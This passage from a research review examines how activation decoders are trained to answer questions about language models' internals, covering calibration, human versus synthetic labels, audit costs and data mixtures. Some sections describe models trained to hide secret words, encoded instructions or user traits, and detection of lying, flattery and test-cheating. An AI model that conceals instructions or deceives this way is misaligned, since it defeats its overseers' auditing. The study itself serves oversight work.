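| Probability of the label "very high" for its confidence | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| A number that the oracle writes, from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

Asking the oracle to rate its confidence as a number doesn't reliably show whether its answer is correct. The oracle based on Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, and the one based on Qwen3.6-27B gave higher ratings on average when it was wrong. Torrielli and colleagues think this happens because chat models tend to express high confidence whatever the question. They got some useful information by instead comparing the probabilities of five labels from "very low" to "very high". The most probable label was nearly always "very high", but its probability tended to be higher when the answer was correct.

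The best method was to score all 20 possible words and pick the one with the highest score. On two of the oracles, this more than doubled the share of correct answers. At least 98% of the wrong free-text answers didn't name any of the 20 words. The oracles instead wrote things like "secret" or "password", or nothing. In 32 to 48% of these cases, scoring the candidates found the right word, compared with 5% for random guessing.

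This is good evidence that a decoder can give a vague answer even when it has more specific information. A generic word like "secret" fits every Taboo model, so it can be more probable than any single candidate, like the generic label in the example with 100 instructions. Better training data might therefore make answers more specific even if the decoder doesn't get better at reading activations.

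But an auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal won't have a list of candidates. For free-text answers, Torrielli and colleagues recommend measuring agreement among 20 samples, though ten gave most of the benefit. The best sampling temperature ranged from 1 to 2 depending on the oracle, and five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a reasonable one. With more labelled data, rescaling the probability of the answer word works about as well and needs only one answer.

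The 6,000 cases involve only 20 words, and some words are much easier than others. On Qwen3-8B, sampling found "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" 12% of the time. An oracle calibrated on known secrets may therefore be less well calibrated on new ones. When Torrielli and colleagues rescaled the answer probabilities on a random half of the Qwen3-8B cases and tested them on the other half, the ECE was 0.018. When they used ten words for the rescaling and the other ten for the test, it was 0.128. But on Qwen3.6-27B, the ECE was about 0.03 either way.

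All four oracles also follow Karvonen and colleagues' training recipe, and every answer is a single word. Nobody has shown that the same measures work for explanations of why a model changed its answer, or for decoders trained on the new questions. Bersia and Gaintseva found that fine-tuning can also leave a decoder unable to report a concept that its input still contains. A confidence score for the answer the decoder does give may not reveal this omission.

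## What do human labels add to synthetic ones?

Researchers use "hand-labelled" to describe data from three different kinds of work, and in all three the labellers look at something other than the activations.

| What people do | What they look at | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a neuron or feature | Inputs that activate it | "Peacock tail feathers" |
| Annotate text | The text, often years before anyone takes activations from it | A film review marked as negative |
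| Write seeds or check generated items | Prompts, dialogues and labels | The first control prompts for LatentQA |

### People describing neurons

A neuron is a single number that a layer computes, and it takes a different value for each input. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, collected human descriptions of about 20,000 neurons from seven image models. They called the dataset MILANNOTATIONS and built it as follows:

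1. For each neuron, a program found the 15 images that activated it most and highlighted the regions where it was active.
2. Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, looked at the highlighted regions.
3. Each worker summarised in one sentence what the regions showed.

Workers first had to pass a short test in which they picked the best description for each of two other neurons. They spent about 30 seconds on each description and earned $0.08 for it, so the 60,000 descriptions would have taken about 500 hours and cost about $4,800 in wages.

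The workers' descriptions of the same neuron had an average BERTScore of only 0.17 to 0.27, depending on the model. Workers can disagree without being wrong. For one neuron, they wrote "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus", which could all be true of the same images. But a model trained on the first description would learn to name objects, while one trained on the other two would learn to name shapes.

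Hernandez and colleagues used these descriptions to train a model called MILAN. On neurons from networks left out of its training, MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38 against the human descriptions. These scores are higher than the agreement among the workers, but the two measures may not have been calculated the same way, so the comparison doesn't show that MILAN agrees with people more than people agree with each other.

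MILAN also has a correction for vagueness. A phrase like "similar colour patterns" fits a great many neurons, so a model that picks the most probable description will use it too often. MILAN therefore picks the description *d* with the highest

score = log p(d | images) − 0.2 log p(d)

where p(d) is the probability that a person would use the description for any neuron at all. Suppose the vague phrase has a probability of 0.03 given the images and 0.02 in general, while "sea life" has 0.02 given the images and 0.0001 in general. The vague phrase scores −3.51 + 0.78 = −2.73, and "sea life" scores −3.91 + 1.84 = −2.07, so "sea life" wins despite being less probable given the images.

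The correction improved agreement with people on all four networks in the test, in one case from 0.27 to 0.35, but some descriptions were still vague. MILAN's description of a "sea life" neuron was "similar color patterns", and its descriptions used about 1,000 different words, compared with 4,600 in the workers' descriptions. Human labels alone therefore don't prevent vague answers. The same correction might help activation decoders, with p(d) replaced by the probability of an answer given only the question.

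#### People against language models

The comparison between human and automatic descriptions of language-model neurons has changed over time. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023) had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2 and hired contractors to write and evaluate explanations for comparison. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-4's explanations were worse than the human ones, and most of the 307,200 scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. A simulator produced the scores, as with Li and colleagues' feature descriptions, and according to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, it also fell short of human performance.

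A year later, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's descriptions of neurons scored slightly higher than a human expert's. Four experts tried describing neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the one with the best scores, who was also an author, then spent six hours describing 100 of them. The expert's descriptions scored 0.55 on average, and those of a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored 0.61.

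The machine had some advantages, though. It made 25 attempts per neuron and kept the best, while the expert made about three. The simulator had also been trained on descriptions by a similar model. The machine's lead was smaller, 0.38 to 0.34, with a simulator that had no such training. For one neuron that responds to text about reinforcement learning, both descriptions identify the subject correctly. The machine's description scored 0.83 and the expert's 0.74, but a reader would learn about the same from either.

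EleutherAI, a research group that develops open tools for interpreting models, also reported in July 2024 that people and language models explain sparse autoencoder features similarly well. But only one person wrote the human explanations, and they covered just 35 features, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. The group also points out that people don't write to maximise an automatic score, and that explanations people find good may need a different measure.

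The information a label writer sees may matter more than whether the writer is human. One feature in EleutherAI's tests was active on a mix of punctuation and words like prepositions, and Llama-3 70B found no pattern in the passages. It worked out what the feature does only from a list of words the feature makes more likely, such as "she" and "her". A person who saw only the passages would probably have found no pattern either.

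People and models also tend to overlook the same things when they write from the same examples. EleutherAI found that explanations based only on the strongest activations don't fit the weaker ones well. A person and a model could study the same strong examples, write the same description and both be wrong about the rest of the feature's behaviour. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether GPT-2's neurons were active on all the text that GPT-4's explanations described, and only on that text, and whether the neurons affected the model's behaviour as the explanations implied. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little causal support. A matching human description would not have revealed these problems if the person had worked from the same passages.

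### People annotating text

Human labels are already common in decoder training, because Karvonen and colleagues took many of their yes-or-no questions from datasets that people had annotated. SST-2, the film-review dataset, comes from a larger collection by Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013). Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each phrase in that collection on a slider from very negative to very positive. SST-2 leaves out the neutral phrases, which readers would probably disagree about most.

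For SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs by Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), Mechanical Turk workers read the caption of a photo, without seeing the photo, and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The instructions therefore set the label, and the workers wrote text to fit it. Pan and colleagues' pipeline has the same structure, with o1-preview in place of the workers.

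Bowman and colleagues checked about a tenth of their 570,000 pairs. Four more workers labelled each of these pairs without knowing which label the writer had intended. Individual labels matched the majority 89% of the time, and all five people agreed on 58% of the pairs. In about 9% of the pairs, the majority chose a different label from the writer's or there was no majority.

If that rate applied to the 48,000 SNLI examples in Karvonen and colleagues' data, about 4,200 labels would be doubtful. The real number may be lower, because people agreed least about sentences that "might be true", which are less useful in a yes-or-no dataset. Still, the check shows that additional readers can find cases where a text doesn't carry out its instruction, which is also one way a LatentQA label can go wrong.

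### What would labelling by hand cost?

The table gives the costs of some past projects. The two automatic ones used 2024 prices.

| What was described | Who wrote the descriptions | Time or cost for each |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in image models | Crowd workers | 30 seconds, $0.08 |
| 100 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | An expert | 3.6 minutes |
| All 458,752 MLP neurons in the same model | GPT-4o-mini | $0.046 |
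| 1.5 million features of GPT-2 (estimate) | Llama 3.1 | Less than $0.001 |

Labels for a decoder would probably take closer to the expert's time than the crowd workers', because the labeller has to read an instruction or a piece of reasoning and then write a question and an answer. Assume three minutes per label:

- Pan and colleagues' 16,732 items would take 16,732 × 3 / 60 ≈ 837 hours, or about five months of full-time work for one person.
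- A million labels would take 50,000 hours, or roughly 28 years of work at 1,800 hours a year.

At the MILANNOTATIONS wage of $9.60 an hour, this would cost about $8,000 and $480,000. Skilled annotators would charge several times as much, and having three people label each item would triple the cost.

However, a decoder dataset may need far fewer than a million written labels. In Karvonen and colleagues' mixture, only the 64,000 LatentQA examples need a writer, and at three minutes each they would take 3,200 hours. A well-funded laboratory could afford that, so cost alone doesn't rule out using human answers.

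Human labelling limits coverage. The expert would have needed about 27,500 hours to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct once. A builder who switches to a new target model can rerun an automatic pipeline overnight, but people would have to redo any labels they wrote about the old model's behaviour.

### Do people make different mistakes?

Crowd workers make many mistakes even on easy questions. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked Mechanical Turk workers whether images contained clear concepts such as lizards, and about 13% of the answers were wrong.

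An error rate like this is especially harmful when what people are looking for is rare. Suppose workers read 1,000 transcripts for signs that a model suspects it is being tested, and ten contain such signs. With a 13% error rate, the workers would correctly flag about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 129 of the other 990, so only about 6% of the flags would be correct.

Having several workers read each transcript helps, but a simple majority vote isn't enough. If their errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a transcript contains the signs:

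P(signs | votes) = 0.01 P(votes | signs) / [0.01 P(votes | signs) + 0.99 P(votes | no signs)]

When all three workers say "yes", the probability is 75%. When two say "yes" and one says "no", it is only 6%, because the "no" cancels one of the "yes" votes. Oikarinen and colleagues combine their workers' answers with a rule like this and report needing about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy.

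They also save money by choosing which images to show. Having three people check a description against every image in the dataset would cost about $600 per neuron. Instead, they mostly show images where the neuron is active and an image model expects to find the concept, then correct the statistics for this selection. The 2026 supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* budgets about $2.20 for a neuron and its description, enough for three people to rate 180 images. The resulting score has an expected error of about 25%, or 20% when the image model's guess is also used as the starting probability in Bayes' rule.

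Repeated votes reduce errors only if the voters make different mistakes. If three people each err independently 13% of the time, their majority will be wrong 4.6% of the time. If a language model misreads 13% of the items in the same way on every run, three runs will agree perfectly and their majority will still be wrong 13% of the time. The model would look far more consistent than the people, but its majority label would be almost three times as likely to be wrong.

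A decoder can average out irregular errors in its training labels, as seems to have happened when Li and colleagues used an online catalogue of feature descriptions, but it learns regular errors. Real errors fall somewhere between fully irregular and fully regular. People also share misunderstandings, especially when the instructions are unclear, and different language models may fail on different items. A person and a model are therefore a more useful pair of labellers than two runs of one model, as long as they don't both rely on the same incomplete evidence.

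Consistency has some value of its own. A model can follow one style, such as always naming the emotion before its cause, through 16,732 items. The three whisker descriptions show how differently people approach the same task. Specificity depends more on the instructions than on the writer. A person who copied the vague sample answers in Pan and colleagues' prompts would write vague labels too. So hand-written seeds have a lot of influence, because a few hours spent improving five sample answers could change thousands of generated ones.

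### Can a language model judge the answers?

Checking an answer takes less work than writing one, so builders often have a second language model do the checking. *Acorn* (2024) compared such judges with people on 3,500 written explanations for answers to commonsense questions. The models' ratings differed from the human majority vote, but no more than one would expect on a subjective task. *Acorn* recommends using models during development and for filtering, and human experts for the final test. Today's judges are much stronger than those of 2024, but judging a commonsense explanation is easier than judging a claim about what a model was computing.

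Bauer and colleagues had trouble using more recent models to write questions and judge answers. They rewarded answers that changed with the context, were specific enough to be wrong, added a useful insight, were not obviously false and followed the instructions. Unreliable judging held back both their preference training and their reinforcement learning, and they call the lack of a reliable judge the central bottleneck for reinforcement learning.

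An unreliable judge weakens training. If the judge picks the better answer in 60% of 1,000 pairs, 600 pairs push the decoder in the right direction and 400 push it in the wrong one. The net effect is that of 200 correct pairs, with a good deal of noise added. More pairs would help if the judge's mistakes were random, but if it tends to prefer answers with more technical detail, they will teach the decoder to add such detail whether or not the activation supports it.

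Bauer and colleagues don't report how often their judge agreed with people. By checking 200 pairs at three minutes each, a person could estimate the judge's agreement to within about seven percentage points in ten hours. This may be a better use of human time than writing 200 more labels, since the judge will score many thousands of answers.

### Auditing 400 examples

The same approach works for a whole dataset. Suppose that a person checks 400 randomly chosen items and finds 40 errors. The estimated error rate is 10%, and the usual 95% interval is

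0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) ≈ 0.10 ± 0.03

or about 7% to 13%. At three minutes per item, the audit takes 20 hours. The interval depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the dataset, so 400 items are as informative about a million labels as about 16,732. Halving the width of the interval would take 1,600 items and 80 hours.

A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate in one category. About 20% of LatentQA's items concern personas, so a random sample of 400 would contain around 80 of them. If eight of those were wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the persona error rate would be about 3% to 17%. A builder who suspects that one category has more errors should draw extra items from it.

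The auditor's own mistakes also count. With an error rate of 13%, like that of Oikarinen and colleagues' workers, an auditor would report about 52 errors in 400 perfect labels, more than the 40 in the example. A careful auditor should do much better, but even a 3% error rate matters. If *e* is the true share of wrong labels, the auditor reports

0.97e + 0.03(1 − e)

and setting this equal to 0.10 gives *e* ≈ 7.4%. Having a second person review the 40 reported errors would remove most of the false alarms for about two more hours of work.

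In this kind of audit, a person can catch many of the faults described earlier, such as a reply that doesn't follow its control prompt, an answer that names places the passage doesn't mention, or a label too vague to be wrong. If the builder provides the target model's replies, the person can also check whether the model did what the label describes.

Checking labels against the text doesn't confirm what the activation contains. Take the sentence about Marie and her potatoes, with the question "What is being cooked?" and the label "Potatoes". The auditor reads the sentence and marks the label as correct. But the decoder might receive only the activation over "butter", which may or may not have kept any information about potatoes. The auditor sees only the sentence, so the verdict would be the same either way. Even if all 400 labels passed, the audit would show only that fewer than about 1%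 of the labels misdescribe the text. The share of questions that can't be answered from the activations could still be anything from 0 to 100%.

None of the studies above directly compares human and synthetic labels on the same activations. Bills, Choi and their colleagues compare descriptions of neurons, and they score the descriptions without using them to train a decoder to answer questions. A direct test could start with 5,000 activations and one question about each. People and a language model would answer from the same text, which would take the people about 250 hours, and the builder would train one decoder on each set of answers. The builder would then test both decoders on models with planted secrets, where the correct answers don't depend on either set of labels. If the decoder trained on human labels did better, the builder would still need to check whether those labels were more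 accurate or just more specific, for instance by having the language model rewrite its answers to match their level of detail.

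## How much data is needed, and in what mixture?

Pan and colleagues trained decoders on a quarter, half and all of LatentQA's 16,732 items. They measured each decoder's loss on questions about 500 new control prompts, split roughly evenly among supplied information, goals and personas. The loss fell as the dataset grew, and they conclude that more data would improve decoders further.

That is a reasonable bet for the next doubling, but three dataset sizes say little about where the improvement would stop. Losses often follow a curve of the form

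loss = floor + A / Nᵅ

where N is the number of items. The curve has three unknowns, so it fits any three points exactly as long as the improvement is slowing down, and small errors then move the floor a long way. Suppose the losses were 1.20, 1.10 and 1.05. Each doubling gains half as much as the one before, which puts the floor at 1.00. If the middle loss had been 1.11 instead, the floor would be 0.93.

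Pan and colleagues made the smaller datasets by sampling control prompts, so the number of different instructions shrank along with the number of questions. A builder therefore can't tell from this test whether to write new instructions or more questions about the old ones.

### Why the split goes by control prompt

Each control prompt has several questions with heavily overlapping answers. For example, one of Pan and colleagues' sample instructions is to express despair only through paradoxes. The questions are about how the model would discuss hope, purpose or the passage of time, and each answer is some version of "with paradoxes that convey despair". A decoder that had learned four of these answers could produce the fifth just by recognising the activations from training.

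A random split of the questions would let this happen almost every time. Suppose there are 1,000 instructions with four questions each, and the builder holds out 10% of the questions at random. A held-out question concerns an unseen instruction only if the other three questions about that instruction are also held out, which has a probability of 0.1³, or one in a thousand. The other 99.9% of held-out questions would partly measure memory. Splitting by control prompt keeps all four questions on the same side of the split.

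The same applies to making a smaller training set. A random quarter of the questions would still include at least one question about 68% of the instructions (1 − 0.75⁴), so the decoder would lose much less than three quarters of the variety.

Pan and colleagues generated their test instructions much as they did the training data and removed any already in the training set. Removing only exact matches would not be enough, because two differently worded requests to sound wistful are almost the same test item. Earlier batches presumably had a lot of this repetition, since in their prompt for generating goals they tell the model to avoid nostalgia, calmness and joy and not to overuse the words "fleeting" and "hint". Because the same model wrote both sets from similar prompts, the test measures how well a decoder handles new instructions, but not new kinds of questions.

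### Larger models

Pan and colleagues also compared Llama models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the loss fell as size increased. Some of that drop would probably occur even without activations, because larger models predict text better in general.

The test with hidden personas is more informative. The easy list mixes scientists with politicians and fictional characters, and the hard list contains only scientists.

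| Model size | Easy list | Hard list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 30% | 12% |
| 3 billion | 96% | 88% |
| 8 billion | 100% | 92% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes between 1 and 3 billion parameters. Each list has 25 personas, and the 8-billion model beats the 3-billion one by only one persona per list. Size isn't the only factor, since a decoder for Gemma-3-4B, a Google model slightly larger than the 3-billion one, scored 90% and 80%.

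The decoder starts as a copy of the target model, so the two grew together. A larger target model may represent Claude Shannon more clearly, or a larger decoder may store more facts about his discoveries. The 1-billion model may also have been at a disadvantage because of the layer being read. Pan and colleagues describe the same training procedure for every size, and for the 8-billion model that meant reading from layer 15, about halfway up. If they kept that setting for Llama-3.2-1B, which has only 16 layers, the smallest decoder was reading the last layer, where activations are mostly about the next word.

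### A million examples of three kinds

Karvonen and colleagues trained on 600,000 context-prediction examples, 336,000 classification questions and 64,000 LatentQA examples. This mixture worked, but they say they didn't tune its proportions much.

The proportions also look different if we count the words that the decoder has to predict. A classification label is one word, while a context-prediction label averages 25.5 tokens if its length varies evenly from 1 to 50. If we assume 25 tokens for a LatentQA label, the mixture works out as follows:

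| Task | Share of examples | Share of label tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 60% | 89% |
| Classification | 34% | 2% |
| LatentQA | 6% | 9% |

How much this matters depends on whether the training program averages the loss over examples or over tokens. Someone who copies the 600,000 to 336,000 to 64,000 ratio but averages the loss differently will train a different decoder.

To find out what each part of the mixture contributes, Karvonen and colleagues trained decoders on LatentQA alone, on LatentQA plus classification, and on all three parts. They compared these decoders with an untrained model on 12 combinations of a target model and a test. The full mixture scored best in ten and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two.

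The result is consistent, but each addition also made the dataset larger, from 64,000 to 400,000 to a million examples. Some of the tests resemble the training data. One group consists of yes-or-no questions about seven new datasets, such as whether a headline is about China, and a decoder trained on 336,000 yes-or-no questions should do well on those.

#### Separating variety from quantity

Karvonen and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison on Qwen3-8B, training two of the three decoders on the same number of examples. The middle row's figures for classification and LatentQA are based on the assumption that the team shrank all three parts equally.

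| Mixture | Context prediction | Classification | LatentQA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without context prediction | 0 | 336,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| Shortened full mixture | 240,000 | 134,000 | 26,000 | 400,000 |
| Full mixture | 600,000 | 336,000 | 64,000 | 1,000,000 |

The shortened mixture beat the one without context prediction on most measures, even though it had far fewer questions and answers. The full mixture did best overall. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that variety and quantity both help.

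The evidence on quantity is cleaner than the evidence on variety, because the shortened and full mixtures differ only in size. The variety comparison holds the number of examples fixed, but not the amount of text. With the label lengths assumed above, the shortened mixture has about 3.6 times as many label tokens as the mixture without context prediction. If context-prediction labels are only 1 to 20 tokens long, as the paper's main text says, the ratio is about 1.7. So the decoder may have gained from variety, from longer labels, or from context prediction being a better task than the ones it replaced. A run on 400,000 context-prediction examples alone would have helped separate these explanations.

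More varied data doesn't always help. When the same group added questions about sparse autoencoder features, the results were mixed and they left that data out.

### Secrets that the models keep

The hardest tests for these mixtures use models that conceal information. Karvonen and colleagues compared their decoder with white-box methods, which use a model's internals, and black-box methods, which only send it prompts and read its replies. The decoder trained on the full mixture produced the Taboo result mentioned earlier, 21% against 4% for the best white-box method. In another test, versions of Llama-3.3-70B receive an extra instruction in base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The models follow the instruction without revealing it. The decoder recovered the instruction 59% of the time, and the best white-box method 52%.

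The decoder also matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three secret-keeping tests. It needed only one question per test, which Karvonen and colleagues chose from two by comparing results on separate validation prompts. The earlier methods used pipelines of up to four steps, tuned by hand for each task.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the mixture. A decoder trained only on LatentQA was within the standard error of the best white-box method on all three tests. On Taboo, adding the other 936,000 examples raised its accuracy from 4.4% to 21%, but reading a single well-chosen activation instead of the whole prompt helped just as much. The full-mixture decoder also did better with the single activation, so the data and the choice of tokens both matter.

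The seven-point lead on base64 instructions is even harder to attribute to the data. Inserting the activations after layer 1 instead of layer 0 improved results on that test by 11%. The prompt also contains the instruction in base64, so a decoder could in principle recover the encoded text and translate it without reading anything the target model had worked out.

A fourth test uses models trained to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips for extreme sports. The decoder receives the difference between the activations of the altered and original models, a kind of input that was not in its training data. An AI investigator then uses the decoder's descriptions to guess what changed. The investigator averaged 2 out of 5, the same as with a method designed for such differences. A score of 2 means it identified the subject of the training. Most of these models behaved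 too normally for the investigator to find anything more, so the test can't distinguish a good mixture from a very good one.

A varied mixture also makes the decoder less sensitive to the learning rate (the size of each training step), a benefit that average scores don't show. On models that conceal the user's gender, the LatentQA-only decoder scored 91% with its best learning rate and 65% with its second best. The full-mixture decoder's scores were fairly stable at all but the highest rate. Anyone who compares two mixtures at a single learning rate could mistake this sensitivity for a difference in data quality.

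#### Where the mixture made no difference

Claude Haiku 3.5 is the clearest exception. Its decoder scored about 35% on PersonaQA with every mixture, while the open models' decoders improved as the mixture grew.

For the Haiku decoder, Karvonen and colleagues also trained all of the weights instead of a LoRA and read from one middle layer instead of three. They found that changing the learning rate could improve its yes-or-no answers while making its open answers worse, or the reverse. Haiku may have learned the invented facts in a form that is easier to read, so even the smallest dataset was enough.

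The effect of the data mixture also varies among open models. On Qwen3-8B, training on LatentQA alone gave poor results on both Taboo and PersonaQA, and adding the other data brought large gains. On Gemma-2-9B, LatentQA alone did nearly as well as the full mixture on some tests. A mixture that suits one target model may therefore be wasteful or inadequate for another.

### A recipe from 2026

Choi and colleagues, who built SynthSys, published a newer recipe in August 2026. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes the version for Qwen3.6-27B:

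| Task | Share | What the label describes |
|---|---|---|
| User modelling | 37.5% | What the target model assumes about its user |
| Context prediction | 37.5% | Text near the activations |
| Response prediction | 20% | What the target model will say |
| Next reasoning step | 5% | How the target model's reasoning continues |

Training took 4,500 steps of 64 examples each, for a total of 288,000 examples and 22.6 million decoder tokens, about a third of the tokens in Karvonen and colleagues' mixture. The new mixture omits the classification datasets and LatentQA, and has a smaller share of context prediction. A quarter of the data now concerns what the target model is about to write.

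The results fit that emphasis. In one test, the decoder answers multiple-choice questions about a reply that the target model hasn't written yet, such as how the reply will begin or which example it will name. The decoder was right 71% of the time. The target model was right 58% of the time when asked the questions itself, and GLM-5.3, a different model that reads only the prompt, was right 48% of the time.

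The decoder did worse at recognising misbehaviour, such as lying, flattering the user or cheating on coding tests, in replies the target model had already written. Its average AUC there was 0.796, below the 0.828 that GLM-5.3 reached by reading the transcript. This may be because the mixture contains no examples of this kind, or because the transcript was better evidence than the activations. The researchers used the decoder only as a baseline and didn't vary its data, so the results don't show whether its mixture is better than the older one.

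They did vary the data for their own method, which adds an observer role to the target model and trains it to answer questions about the model's behaviour. The observer reads the conversation directly instead of receiving extracted activations, but its labels are similar to a decoder's. Some describe what the model will do, and others describe a trait that a hidden system prompt gave it. An equal mix reached an average AUC of 0.904, compared with 0.878 for behaviour labels alone and 0.890 for trait labels alone. These gains are modest but consistent with Karvonen and colleagues' finding that a mixture beats a single task. Accuracy also rose smoothly with the number of examples, at first by a roughly equal amount for each doubling.

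### When a falling loss misleads

Bauer and colleagues warn that the loss on context prediction can fall without the answers getting better. Suppose a label has 25 tokens and only three of them depend on what the activation contains. If training teaches the decoder which words tend to follow which, and this lowers the loss on the other 22 tokens by 0.05 each, the average loss falls by 22 × 0.05 / 25 = 0.044, but the decoder reads activations no better than before. If training instead lowers the loss on the three informative tokens by 0.3 each, the average falls by only 3 × 0.3 / 25 = 0.036.

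A builder should therefore judge a new task by testing the decoder's answers. Bauer and colleagues found that most of the improvement on such tests appeared within the first 10% of training, so a short run is usually enough to tell whether a task helps. They put this at about 200,000 tokens, but 10% of their own 50-million-token runs would be 5 million, so the percentage is probably the safer guide.

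#### Training on one task at a time

To see which tasks helped, Bauer and colleagues also tried training on them one group at a time. The decoder forgot the tasks that weren't in the current group. Each training step changes weights that all the tasks share, and once a task is no longer in the data, the loss doesn't penalise changes that hurt performance on it.

They recommend that at least 10% of the data at every stage come from other tasks, which prevents forgetting. But training in stages brought no meaningful improvement over mixing everything when they tried a first pass with 90% context prediction and 10% conversational questions, then a second with the proportions reversed. They had hoped that the decoder would first learn to read activations and then learn to answer questions.

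Karvonen and colleagues train on the data in nearly random order. They shuffle it, then sort each group of 320 examples by length, so that each batch of 16 contains examples of similar length and wastes less computation on padding. This places short examples next to each other, but for at most 20 steps. Sorting made training about 30% faster without noticeably affecting the results.

#### Training for one narrow task

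Bauer and colleagues first hoped to improve decoders by training them on a set of difficult, narrow tasks about chains of thought. The decoders fairly consistently matched linear probes on these tasks but never clearly beat them. Perhaps the probes had already extracted most of the relevant information from the activations, leaving little for a larger model to add. Or the decoder may have learned roughly the same simple rule as the probe because the labels rewarded nothing more.

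In either case, a probe is the cheaper choice for someone who only wants to detect one property and has labels for it.

### What a training run costs

Karvonen and colleagues report the time for one pass through their mixture. The last column assumes a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour.

| Target model | GPU time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10 hours on an H100 | $30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12 hours on an H100 | $36 |
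| Llama-3.3-70B | 90 GPU-hours on four H200s | $270 |

For the smaller models, a training run costs far less than written labels. The feature explanations that Karvonen and colleagues tried and then dropped cost about $1,000, which would pay for more than 30 training runs on Qwen3-8B. If a tenth of a run is enough to test a task, a builder could try ten mixtures for another $30. Few published papers compare mixtures, and at these prices the cost of compute can't be the main reason. Making the data and judging the answers probably take most of the effort.

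### Which comparisons are invalid

Comparing scores from different papers and crediting the best one to its data would be a mistake for most of the decoders here.

| Comparison | What differs besides the data |
|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues' decoder and Karvonen and colleagues' LatentQA-only decoder | Layers, method of insertion, and half of the second decoder's examples have only one to three activations |
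| Claude Haiku 3.5 and the open models | Weights trained, number of layers, method of insertion |
| Taboo scores of 21% in Karvonen and colleagues and 46.6% in Bauer and colleagues | Target model and the tokens that the decoder reads |
| Bersia and Gaintseva's decoders and Karvonen and colleagues' | Same data recipe, but the first group inserts activations at layer 18 instead of layer 1 |
| The 2026 recipe for Qwen3.6-27B and any earlier one | Size of the target model, all layers instead of one at a time, number of tokens, tests |

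These differences can be as large as the effects of the data. Bauer and colleagues raised their benchmark score by 0.025 just by reading from layer 22 instead of layer 18, almost as much as the 0.030 they gained from switching to the target model's own text. They trained their decoders on 50 million tokens, while Karvonen and colleagues used 65 million, so they retrained a decoder with the original recipe on 50 million tokens before comparing the two.

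Decoders trained on the same number of tokens may still see different numbers of examples. Suppose an example has 20 placeholder tokens, one for each activation from a single layer, and 45 tokens of other text, for a total of 65. Reading five layers raises the number of placeholders to 100 and the total to 145. If placeholders count towards the budget, 50 million tokens cover about 345,000 examples instead of 770,000, so the decoder that reads five layers learns from fewer than half as many labels.
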